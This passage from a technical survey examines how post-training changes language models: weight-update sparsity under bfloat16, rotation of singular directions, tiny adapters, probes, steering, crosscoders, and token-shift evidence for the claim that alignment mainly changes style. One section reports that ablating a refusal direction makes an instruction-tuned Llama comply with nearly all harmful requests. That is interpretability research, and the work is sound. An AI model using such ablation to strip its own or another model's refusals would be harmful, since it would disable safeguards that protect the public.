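All the models in this comparison store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with 8 bits for the exponent and 7 for the digits after the first. The format has 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. A weight of 0.02 lies between $2^{-6}$ and $2^{-5}$, where neighbouring values are $2^{-13}$, or about 0.00012, apart. Adding 0.00001 to that weight moves it less than half a gap, so it rounds back to the old value and the saved file doesn't change.

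A single step of reinforcement learning usually changes the weights even less. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that most weights in Qwen3-8B have a size between 0.001 and 0.1, while most one-step updates are between 0.0000001 and 0.000001. Of the weights that changed in a 32-bit copy of the model, only 1.27% also changed in the 16-bit copy. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that in a 30-billion-parameter model, over 99.4% of the 32-bit weights changed between one synchronisation and the next, but under 1% of the bfloat16 weights did. In a format that keeps more digits than bfloat16, the share that changed rose to 2.4%.

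Whether the missing steps are permanently lost depends on the training setup, as Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) explain in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*. If the only copy of the weights is in bfloat16, every step that rounds away is lost. In the standard setup, the optimiser (the program that adjusts the weights) keeps a 32-bit master copy in which small steps add up, and the 16-bit weight changes once their total passes half the gap to the next 16-bit value. For a weight of 0.02 and steps of 0.000001, this takes about 60 steps in the same direction. Two papers from October 2026 report in their titles that most updates are lost: *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, on reinforcement learning, and *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, on models that connect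 vision and language to a robot's actions.

These figures mostly describe single steps, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues counted changes over whole training runs. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, tested the precision explanation over whole runs. They first replaced the fixed tolerance, which can miscount changes in both directions, with a test that treats two weights as equal only if their stored bits are identical. Under the fixed tolerance, for example, weights of 0.000001 and 0.000002 count as equal although they are about 134 representable values apart. By the new test, reinforcement learning changes between 8% and 64% of the weights, and supervised fine-tuning between 81% and 99%. Reinforcement learning still changes fewer weights, but at 64% its changes no longer look very sparse.

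They then raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, so that more steps would clear the rounding threshold, and the sparsity largely disappeared. They also cite *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which found that the sparsity mostly vanishes when the weights are stored in 32 bits, with no improvement on the task. Both results are consistent with most weights receiving updates and rounding removing the small ones. Developers usually choose higher learning rates for supervised fine-tuning, so part of the contrast between training methods in public checkpoints may come from step size.

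Zhu and colleagues nevertheless reject rounding as the whole explanation. Their training software accumulates updates in 32 bits, so a weight repeatedly pushed in one direction should eventually change. They compared five models that started from the same weights but were trained with different data and algorithms. In one layer, the sets of changed weights had an overlap of 0.55 to 0.60 (the number of weights changed in both runs, divided by the number changed in either), against 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. Small weights changed more often than average, as expected from rounding, because representable values are closer together near zero. But the updates also tended to avoid the weights that contribute most to a matrix's dominant directions. When the researchers rotated the weights in selected layers before training, without changing the model's outputs, the overlap fell to chance in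 those layers and stayed high elsewhere. Something about the arrangement of the pretrained weights therefore affects which weights change, and rounding makes the pattern more visible.

These weights really are unchanged in the finished model, since people normally run the 16-bit file. An auditor who compares the 16-bit files of two releases will find those weights identical. But this is poor evidence that training left most of the network alone.

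### Rotation and scaling

Another way to describe an update is by what it does to a matrix's structure. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as

$$W = U \Sigma V^\top$$

where the columns of $V$ are input directions at right angles to each other, the columns of $U$ are the matching output directions, and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, the factors by which $W$ stretches each input direction. He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, compared these parts in the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and two models derived from it, one through instruction tuning and one through fine-tuning on long reasoning texts. They found that

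$$W_{\text{post}} \approx (U_{\text{base}} Q)(\alpha \Sigma_{\text{base}})(V_{\text{base}} Q)^\top$$

Here $\alpha$ is a single scaling factor and $Q$ is a rotation that is nearly the same for the input and output directions. They report the same pattern in other model families and after reinforcement learning.

To check the scaling, they replaced the instruction-tuned model's singular values with rescaled ones from the base model. Accuracy stayed at about 85% on grade-school math but fell from 30% to 26% on harder science questions. Using singular values from a different pretrained model with the same architecture reduced every score to zero. To check the rotation, they put the base model's input directions back into the attention matrices but kept the new output directions, and the model produced nonsense. Applying the output side's rotation to the input side as well brought accuracy back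 to 84.5%.

They see this as a reason why post-training depends on what pretraining has built. The algebra allows a plainer reading. Multiplying out the formula gives

$$W_{\text{post}} \approx \alpha\, U_{\text{base}} (Q \Sigma_{\text{base}} Q^\top) V_{\text{base}}^\top$$

If $Q$ mixes only directions whose singular values are nearly equal, then $Q \Sigma Q^\top$ is nearly $\Sigma$, and apart from the scaling the matrix has hardly changed. The two rotations cancel. Turning only one side removes the cancellation, which would explain the collapse in the second test. Large matrices have many closely spaced singular values, and a small update can turn the corresponding directions a long way. Zhu and colleagues give the relevant limit for the subspace spanned by the top $k$ directions, whose angle of rotation $\varphi$ satisfies

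$$\sin \varphi \le \frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_2}{\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1}}$$

where $\lVert \Delta W \rVert_2$ is the largest singular value of the update. When two neighbouring singular values almost coincide, the right-hand side exceeds 1 and the limit allows any angle. Matching rotations are thus roughly what one would see after a small update of almost any kind.

A change that is "only a rotation" can still be complex. A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free parameters, half as many as the full matrix. The formula rules out some changes, especially uneven changes to the singular values, but it still allows a great deal of new behaviour.

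Zhu and colleagues, unlike He and Cao, found that supervised fine-tuning distorts the singular values and turns the leading directions substantially, while reinforcement learning barely affects either. Differences in measurement may explain part of the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues count a uniform rescaling as drift, while He and Cao do not count it as distortion. Zhu and colleagues' measure also does not detect rotations within the leading group. Some disagreement remains, because He and Cao claim one pattern for all kinds of post-training and Zhu and colleagues report two.

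### Adapters, down to 13 numbers

Subtracting checkpoints shows how far training did move the weights. An adapter shows how small a movement would have been enough. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original matrix frozen and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W_0 + AB$$

$A$ has $r$ columns and $B$ has $r$ rows, so the update has rank at most $r$. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix with $r = 1$, training adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million, but adding $AB$ still changes nearly every entry of the matrix. This is the opposite of the pattern in the public checkpoints.

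*LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that rank-one adapters can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) describes supervised training of a rank-one adapter for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The adapter had less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the model. If a rank-one update is enough, the task does not require the nearly full-rank updates that ordinary training produces.

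Even rank one means about 3 million numbers for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, because every adapted matrix needs its own pair of vectors. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much lower with a method they call TinyLoRA:

$$W' = W + U \Sigma \Big( \sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i \Big) V^\top$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ now hold only the leading singular directions of $W$ (two in the main experiments), and each $P_i$ is a small, fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_1, \dots, v_u$, which many weight matrices can share. In the extreme case, a single number controls the update to the entire model.

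After reinforcement learning on GSM8K with 13 such numbers (26 bytes in total), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on that benchmark. The size of the gain is unclear because the paper gives the model's starting accuracy as 76% in the text and 88.2% in its main results table. The gain is clearer from training on harder problems, which raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 numbers and to 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning of all 7.6 billion weights. Thirteen numbers gave about two-thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, although the starting and full fine-tuning scores come from an earlier study by other researchers.

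Supervised fine-tuning did much worse under the same restriction. On GSM8K, it reached 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, while reinforcement learning reached 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million. Morris and colleagues suggest that it needs more numbers because the model has to absorb more information. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit per attempt. Their GSM8K run had 7,500 problems, four attempts at each and three passes through the data, so the rewards contained at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. In supervised fine-tuning, the model has to fit every token of a written solution, including its incidental wording, which takes more capacity. This explanation fits the results but has not been proven.

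Morris and colleagues suggest that so few numbers can be enough because the model already has the knowledge and only its style has to change, for example towards longer answers. That would link the small-change claim to the style-only claim, but the experiment doesn't test it. The starting models had already been instruction-tuned, and all the tasks were mathematical. Llama models needed to update roughly ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and the researchers mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Larger models needed fewer updated parameters than smaller ones, so the smallest workable update depends heavily on what the starting model can already do.

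### From weights to behaviour

The 4096 × 4096 matrix from earlier has a norm of 64. A rank-one update $\Delta W = ab^\top$, where $a$ and $b$ have length 1, has a norm of 1, so the relative change is 1/64, or about 1.6%. For an input $x$ of length 1, the original output has a typical length of $64/\sqrt{4096} = 1$, and the update adds $a(b \cdot x)$. If $x$ points in a random direction, $b \cdot x$ is around 1/64 and the output changes by about 1.6%. But if $x$ points along $b$, then $b \cdot x = 1$, and the change is as large as the original output, provided the matrix stretches $b$ about as much as an average direction.

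If an update with the same norm is spread evenly over all 4,096 directions, each of its singular values is 1/64. This update has the highest possible rank, but for every input the change is only 1.6% of a typical output. The rank-one update looks far simpler but can completely overturn the output in one case.

Ordinary training tends to produce the concentrated kind of update. Each token in the training data contributes a rank-one term to the gradient, and its $b$ is the input vector that token produced at the matrix. Updates therefore tend to line up with real inputs, so random directions are a poor guide to their effect. If unrelated prompts share such a direction, a low-rank update can affect them too.

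For a small update $\Delta$ to all the weights $\theta$, Zhu and colleagues use a standard approximation for the change in a model's answer probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta + \Delta} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta^\top F \Delta$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model's distribution over answers, and the matrix $F$, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive that distribution is to weight changes in each direction. In practice this sensitivity is very uneven, so the distance the weights move doesn't directly measure how much behaviour changes. Earlier work cited by Zhu and colleagues found that disturbing the weights behind a weight matrix's dominant directions sharply damages reasoning, and reinforcement learning leaves these weights mostly unchanged.

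A large distance doesn't imply a large difference in behaviour, either. Zhu and colleagues examined two models that other researchers had trained from Qwen3-14B-Base and matched for performance in mathematics. The model trained with supervised fine-tuning differed from the base model in 81% of its weights, and the one trained with reinforcement learning differed in 32%. A rotation like the one used in the overlap experiment can change a large share of a layer's weights without changing any answer.

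For any input $x$, a matrix's output cannot change by more than $\lVert \Delta W \rVert_2 \lVert x \rVert$, where $\lVert \Delta W \rVert_2$ is the largest singular value of the weight change. If that value is close enough to zero, the matrix's output will change little on every prompt, including untested ones. In the rank-one example, this limit equals the length of a typical output, so it still allows a large change. Even a tight limit applies to only one matrix, and small changes can grow as they pass through dozens of layers.

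## The second meaning applied to activations: internal representations change only slightly

Activations need to be compared directly, because a small weight update can change them a great deal on some prompts, and a model's answers can stay the same even after a large update. Let $h_{\text{base}}(x)$ and $h_{\text{post}}(x)$ be the activation vectors of a base model and its post-trained version at the same layer and position in a text $x$.

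The distance between $h_{\text{base}}$ and $h_{\text{post}}$ is hard to interpret, because a model can represent the same things with larger activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, saw something like this in Google's Gemma 2 2B, whose chat version has larger activations than its base version. Most researchers therefore find something meaningful in one model's activations and check whether it still works in the other.

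The simplest thing to look for is stored information. A linear probe for truth, for example, consists of a direction $t$ and computes

$$p(x) = \sigma(t \cdot h(x))$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the statement $x$ is true. A common choice for $t$ is the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones. In probe transfer, researchers fit $t$ on the base model and apply it, unchanged, to the post-trained one.

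The same direction can also be used to steer the model. Adding $\lambda t$ to the activations while the model runs, with $\lambda$ setting the strength, should push its answers towards "true" if later layers use that direction. Projecting the direction out of the activations should weaken the behaviour that depends on it. The third kind of comparison uses a crosscoder, which learns a dictionary of directions from both models at once, so researchers need not choose in advance which properties to look for.

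### The wrapper account

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) made an influential prediction about what such comparisons would show. They describe a capability as a function $f$ whose output a linear readout can recover at some layer. They argue that fine-tuning rarely alters $f$ and usually adds a small transformation $g$, which they call a wrapper, so that the model computes $g(f(x))$.

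They compiled a transformer from a short program that counts how often one letter occurs in a string, so they knew exactly what the model computed. They then fine-tuned it to count a different letter, on strings in which the two counts often differed by a fixed number $q$. A model can get those strings right by adding $q$ to the old count, but this fails when the difference is not $q$. They ran similar experiments with small models trained from scratch on strings from artificial grammars. Pruning a few weights or neurons often removed the wrapper that fine-tuning had added and restored the old behaviour. Linear probes could still recover the old answers, and a few steps of training on pretraining data revived the lost capability. They also report supporting results from language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

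These models were very small, and the researchers had deliberately planted a shortcut that favored learning a wrapper. They also limited their claim to fine-tuning with a low learning rate, often 10 to 1,000 times lower than in pretraining. But the idea spread. It fits Lee and colleagues' finding that training against toxicity bypasses a capability rather than removing it. Minder and colleagues list many later studies suggesting that fine-tuning repurposes existing abilities, but they consider the evidence inconclusive because much of it comes from toy models or single circuits.

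In the original experiments, the wrapper was often in the second half of the network. This finding has held up less well in larger models, where Laubrock traced one change in judgement to the early layers by exchanging layers and activations between checkpoints.

### Facts, truth and refusal

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with their developers' instruction-tuned versions and with versions that had received only supervised fine-tuning. They used causal tracing to find where each model stores a fact. They gave the model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked whether it was true. Then they replaced the activation at one layer and token with the corresponding activation from a true statement ("The city of Paris is in France") and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".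 Repeating this for every layer and token maps where the relevant information lies.

The maps for the Llama base and instruction-tuned models had correlations between 0.98 and 0.998 on all seven datasets. The method makes high correlations more likely because it sets everything in the lower half of each map's range to zero, so large areas match automatically. Individual entries still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same few places therefore matter in both models, though sometimes to different degrees.

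The truthfulness direction survived post-training even more clearly. Probes were fitted on five sets of simple true and false statements and tested on a sixth. On the instruction-tuned Llama's activations, the base model's probe reached 81% to 99% accuracy, and the instruction-tuned model's own probe reached 82% to 99%. The base model's probe did better on three of the six test sets. Steering gave the same result. The base model's direction moved the instruction-tuned model's answers 66% to 90% of the possible distance towards the opposite verdict, and the instruction-tuned model's own direction moved them 62% to 88%.

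To find a direction for refusal, they subtracted the average activations on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones. They then removed this direction while the model responded to harmful requests, or added it while the model responded to harmless ones. The table shows how often the instruction-tuned Llama refused.

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
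|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruction-tuned model itself | 1% | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuned model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction has almost no effect here. The Allen Institute for AI trained the supervised fine-tuned model in the table separately from Meta's instruction-tuned model, starting from the same base model, yet its refusal direction transfers fairly well. The two rounds of post-training apparently produced similar directions, both different from the one this method extracts from the base model.

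Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base direction transfers poorly. The results for Gemma 2 9B support this, since removing the base direction lowered its refusals of harmful requests only from 98% to 87%. The results for Qwen 1.5 0.5B support it only partly. Adding the base direction made Qwen refuse 27% of harmless requests, while adding its own direction made it refuse 68%, but removing the base direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%. The way the directions were measured may also partly explain the low similarity between the Llama directions. Du and colleagues used the token position that worked best for each model, which was the fourth from the end for the base model and the last for the instruction-tuned one. Activations at different positions differ even within one model.

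The opposite transfer does work. Du and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which adding a chat model's refusal direction to its base model made the base model refuse too. The base model's later layers can therefore already turn this direction into a refusal. It mostly lacks the earlier step, in which a harmful request produces the direction.

They also tested whether entropy neurons, which adjust a model's confidence without changing which token it ranks first, explain why base and post-trained models differ in confidence. In five pairs of models, 8 to 10 of the top 10 entropy neurons were the same before and after post-training, and their strength was nearly identical. The difference in confidence must therefore come from elsewhere in the network.

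### Dictionaries for two models

Crosscoders build on sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Ideally each entry stands for a recognisable concept. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note from Anthropic that they call preliminary, extended the idea to pairs of models. For a base and a chat model, the crosscoder approximates the activations as

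$$h_{\text{base}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b_{\text{base}} \qquad h_{\text{chat}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b_{\text{chat}}$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the strength of entry $j$ on the text $x$, which both models share, $d_j$ is that entry's direction in each model, and the vectors $b$ are constants. If $d_j^{\text{base}}$ shrinks to almost nothing during training, the base model seems to have no use for entry $j$, and one might conclude that chat tuning created it. Minder and colleagues call an entry chat-only if its base direction is less than about a fifth as long as its chat direction.

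An early study, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, found that entries exclusive to one model were hard to interpret because they tended to be active on many texts and to respond to several unrelated things.

Minder and colleagues found two flaws in the method that produce false chat-only entries. To keep the sums short, the original training objective penalises each active entry by $f_j(x)(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert)$. If a concept is present but weaker in the base model, the cheapest solution can be to cut its base direction to zero and accept a small error. The crosscoder can also describe the same concept through other entries on the base side. To detect both problems, they take an entry's chat direction and find the multiple $\beta$ of it that best explains each model's activations. The ratio

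$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

is near 0 for an entry that really is specific to the chat model, and near 1 for one that is equally present in both.

They tested this on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The original method produced 3,176 chat-only entries, but most were not specific to the chat model, and the worst affected were also the hardest to interpret. A different training rule, which keeps only the most active entries and does not penalise length, produced chat-only entries that mostly passed the test. These entries cover more than layout and tone. Some respond to harmful requests, and others to questions about the model's own feelings, false claims by the user, or a requested length for the answer.

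To see how much these entries matter, they ran the base model up to the middle layer, added chosen entries to its activations, and passed the result through the upper half of the chat model. They measured how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from those of the full chat model. Adding the whole dictionary closed 78% of this gap over the second to tenth tokens of each answer and 59% over complete answers. Adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 top-ranked entries closed 50% of the gap over those early tokens, while adding the less specific half closed only 6%. The gap was more than three times as large over those early tokens as over complete answers.

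About 40% of the chat-only entries were active mainly on the chat template, the special tokens that mark where the user's and the model's turns begin and end. Minder and colleagues therefore copied the chat model's activations at these tokens alone and kept the base model's activations everywhere else. This worked as well as adding the most chat-specific half of the entries, or slightly better. The location makes sense because the last template tokens come between the user's message and the answer, so a model can gather information about the request there and determine the kind of reply before generating any of it. Base models have also usually had little training on these tokens, so fine-tuning can readily give them a new function.

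A change at a few positions may still be large, since those positions may determine whether the model helps or refuses. The experiment also covers only half of the network, because the upper layers always came from the chat model. Over complete answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder missed mattered at least as much as the part it captured. The wrapper account depends on whether chat tuning created a concept or only changed when an existing one becomes active, and a crosscoder cannot distinguish between the two, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge.

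### Reasoning training

Models trained to reason at length often backtrack by writing "Wait" and trying another approach. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied this in a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the written reasoning of its R1 model. They took activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtracking step, averaged them, and subtracted the overall average. They did this separately for the reasoning model and the original base model, using the same texts for both.

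The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, compared with around 0.02 for two random directions. Adding either direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack more often, and the base model's direction worked about as well as the other. Adding either to the base model had no such effect. The base model thus represents something that precedes backtracking but does not backtrack in response. By contrast, the base model could respond to the refusal direction but seldom produced it.

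Ward and colleagues examined only one reasoning model, and the direction they found is just part of the mechanism behind backtracking. It is also present in much ordinary text, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Adding random noise also increased the number of "Wait" tokens, though by less than adding the direction did.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild the effect of reasoning training from such parts. They used sparse autoencoders to sort the sentences in a reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result. For each category they trained a vector to add to the base model's activations, making the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's next token. In the final test, the base model generated the answer while the reasoning model ran alongside. Wherever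 their predicted next tokens differed, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add.

The result depended heavily on how the reasoning model had been trained. In four pairs where it was trained with reinforcement learning, steering closed about 76% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model, averaged over three mathematics tests. In four pairs where it was trained by supervised fine-tuning on another model's solutions, the paper reports 11%, although the figures in its results table average 8.5%. The fairest comparison is between two 32B models that started from the same base and reached nearly the same scores.

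| Reasoning model | Test | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (reinforcement learning) | GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (reinforcement learning) | MATH500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill (supervised fine-tuning) | GSM8K | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| R1-Distill (supervised fine-tuning) | MATH500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

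They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while supervised fine-tuning on another model's solutions teaches it new ones. This would also explain the backtracking result. The pair that Ward and colleagues studied is in the supervised group, and it showed almost no recovery in the steering experiments.

The average of 76% somewhat overstates the result. For the 7B and 32B models trained with reinforcement learning, steering closed only 49% to 60% of the gap on the two harder tests. The reasoning model also determined where and how to intervene throughout. Venhoff and colleagues argue that a handful of vectors, added at 5% to 12% of the tokens, could not pass on the answers. Their controls partly support this. The base model did worse with vectors of the same length but random direction than with no steering, and choosing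 the category at random reduced recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. However, determining when to check a result may itself require detecting that something is wrong. If so, the reasoning model, which was supposed to supply only the timing, did part of the reasoning.

A trained vector may also do more than activate capabilities the base model already has. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) cites earlier work in which trained steering vectors alone matched fully fine-tuned models, and finds that such vectors often keep some of their effect when moved to a closely related model. This transfer suggests that related models share the relevant directions, but it doesn't establish that the base model already used them for reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method of training the vectors may partly explain the low recovery after supervised fine-tuning.

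All of these studies compare a model before and after training. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, through 13 checkpoints of RLVR, from step 200 to step 2,600. They took grade-school problems that the model had solved and planted an arithmetic error in an early step of the solution, for example by adding 3 to one of the numbers. At each checkpoint they trained probes to detect the error from activations at later steps. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random case with an error above a random case without one. Guessing gives 0.5.

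When the planted error was an added 3, the score stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints, a range smaller than the uncertainty of a single measurement. Two other types of error gave equally narrow ranges. For one of them, which rescaled a result, training step accounted for about a third of the small variation ($R^2 = 0.345$). If this $R^2$ comes from a straight-line fit, the trend would be tiny but just statistically significant in an ordinary test on 13 points, although the paper describes drift as indistinguishable from zero.

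A probe trained to tell early checkpoints from late ones scored 0.93 at the token where the model gives its final answer, but was close to chance at the intermediate reasoning steps. RLVR had therefore changed the activations, mostly where the model was about to answer.

The study examined a single model with a billion parameters on one kind of arithmetic. The model's first-try accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3% during the period, so a large internal change would have been surprising. The model had undergone earlier post-training, and the first checkpoint came after 200 steps of RLVR, so the study cannot show how any of these activations differ from a base model's. It also does not show whether longer or larger RLVR runs add capabilities.

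### What a working probe shows

People often go from "the probe still works" to "the representation has not changed". How far that is justified depends first on whether the researchers retrained the probe. Suppose post-training multiplied every activation by some invertible matrix $M$, so that $h_{\text{post}} = M h_{\text{base}}$. A new probe with the direction $t' = (M^{-1})^\top t$ would then give

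$$t' \cdot h_{\text{post}} = t \cdot h_{\text{base}}$$

and would make exactly the same predictions as the old one, even if $M$ had turned every direction in the space. Bangera and Gupta trained new probes at each checkpoint, so their steady scores show that the information about errors remained available, but not that it stayed in the same form. Their comparison of early and late checkpoints is better evidence for the latter, because it should have picked up any consistent shift at the reasoning steps. They also predict that probes trained on a base model would carry over to RLVR checkpoints. Nobody has to take that on trust, since fitting a probe on one checkpoint and running it on another is easy, but they did not report doing so.

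A probe that transfers without retraining shows more, because it means that a particular direction still separates the same cases. But the probe computes only one number, $t \cdot h$, from an activation vector that has 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B. The activations may have changed in any way that keeps this number roughly the same. In the Llama results, for example, the truth direction transferred, but the refusal direction, taken from neighbouring layers of the same two models, did not.

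Neither kind of probe shows what the model does with the information. For example, $t \cdot h$ could be $+2$ for true statements and $-2$ for false ones in both models. The base model's later layers might multiply this number by 3 and add the result to the score for answering "TRUE", while the post-trained model's later layers multiply it by $-3$ instead. The same probe would be perfect on both models, even though they give opposite answers. Steering can reveal the difference because it tests whether changing the activation changes the answer. It revealed this kind of difference in the backtracking study, where both models had the direction but only one used it.

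Steering can also work when probing does poorly. The base model's backtracking direction was effective for steering the reasoning model but poor at predicting when it would backtrack. A probe that fails after post-training doesn't prove that the information is gone, since post-training may have moved it to another direction, where a retrained probe would find it.

Du and colleagues ran a stricter test with their simple factual statements, putting one model's activations into the other to see whether they still worked. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but activations from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. The researchers infer that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and develops new ones alongside them, though the failures might also reflect a change of scale that the base model cannot handle. The two sets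 of activations were not interchangeable, even though the facts were in the same places in both models and the truth probes transferred almost perfectly.

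## Third meaning: alignment alters only style and format

The style-only claim needs a rule for separating content from form. One can write such a rule as a function $c$ that takes any answer $y$ and returns its content, with the same result for two answers exactly when their content is the same. For a prompt $x$, the probability of an answer then splits into two factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(c(y) \mid x) \cdot P(y \mid c(y), x)$$

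The first factor is the probability that the model expresses this content, and the second is the probability that it words the content this way. The style-only claim is that alignment changes only the second factor.

Taken literally, this claim is false, because a base model often responds to a question with more questions, while the aligned model answers it. Defenders usually mean the weaker claim that the base model could readily have produced the content of the aligned answer. The weaker claim allows the first factor to change, so it can hold even in the earlier example of a model that switches from mostly complying to mostly refusing. Most of the evidence concerns the weaker claim, although people often word their conclusions as the literal claim.

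Both versions depend on $c$, so a test is fair only if the researcher fixes $c$ before anyone sees the results. If the researcher first looks at which words alignment changed and then calls those words style, no result can count against the claim. The researcher could instead decide in advance that two answers have the same content if they make the same factual statements and recommendations, and have readers compare them without knowing which model wrote which. Under this rule, "Great question! The dose is 200 mg" has the same content as "The dose is 200 mg", but "The dose is 400 mg" does not. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* uses a different method, isolating what a model can learn when only its output layer is trained.

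### Ranking the aligned model's words

The best-known evidence for the style-only claim is the token distribution shift that Lin and colleagues measured in 2023. They had an aligned model write an answer by always picking its most probable token, then had the base model predict each next token of that answer. At each position, they ranked the base model's vocabulary by probability and recorded the rank $\eta$ of the aligned model's token. They called the position unshifted if $\eta = 1$, marginal if $\eta$ was 2 or 3, and shifted if $\eta$ was greater than 3.

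Over 1,000 queries, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and 92.2% were either unshifted or marginal. The main example compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version. The researchers also compared Llama 2 with Vicuna and Mistral 7B with Mistral-Instruct; Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct had only supervised fine-tuning. They report that 5% to 7% of positions were shifted across the three pairs, but give the range as 5% to 8% in their conclusion.

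The shifted tokens were similar in all three pairs. Many open an answer ("Hello", "Thank", "Of course"), introduce a list ("Here", "including") or begin a closing reminder ("Remember"). Others belong to warnings and refusals, such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry". Words that carry facts were mostly unshifted. In one answer about a dog breed, the base model's top-ranked tokens included "Chihuahua" and the details of the dog's weight and length. Shifts also became rarer as an answer went on. After about five tokens, the aligned model's choice ranked better than fifth, on average, in the base model's predictions.

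*Nudging* (2024) repeats the analysis with larger models, including Llama 2 70B and Gemma 2 27B, and adds that shifts occur mostly where the base model is uncertain. The base model gave its most likely token a probability below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but these included over 80% of the shifted positions. This makes sense because a small change in probabilities can reorder close candidates but can't displace a near-certain one. The pattern doesn't show whether the changes are stylistic, because a model can be uncertain about which of two dates is right as well as about how to begin a sentence.

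Lin and colleagues take these results as evidence that alignment mainly changes style, but they appear to have based their "stylistic" category on inspecting the shifted tokens rather than on a rule set beforehand. The category includes "cannot" and "sorry", although refusals are at best a borderline case of style.

The 77.7% also needs a baseline, such as the agreement rate between two base models from different companies. Those models would agree on many tokens too, because any competent language model can predict much of any text, including the second half of a long word or the "of" in "as a matter of fact".

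### What the base model gets for free

In this test, the base model predicts each token of an answer that the aligned model generated, so it never writes an answer of its own. At position 50, it predicts from the aligned model's first 49 tokens, and whatever it predicts, the aligned model's token is used as context for position 51. If an answer starts with "I'm sorry, but I", almost any language model will continue with a refusal, so the test counts only the first few tokens as shifted, even though they determined the rest of the answer.

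Suppose the two models agreed with probability 0.777 at each position, independently of all the others. The probability that the base model, picking its favourite token each time, would follow the aligned answer unaided for 20 tokens is then

$$0.777^{20} \approx 0.006$$

Even the weaker condition that all 20 tokens are among the base model's top three has a probability of only $0.922^{20}$, or about 0.2. This calculation treats tokens as independent, which is a simplification. Shifts are more common near the start of an answer, which lowers the probability for the first 20 tokens, and some answers are much more predictable than others, which raises it. Choosing a different token also doesn't necessarily change the content, since the base model might write "Certainly" where the aligned model wrote "Sure" and then make the same point. The calculation only shows that two models can have high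 per-token agreement and still almost never write the same answer.

There is a sound way to use the same measurements. The distance between the two models' distributions over whole answers is a sum over positions:

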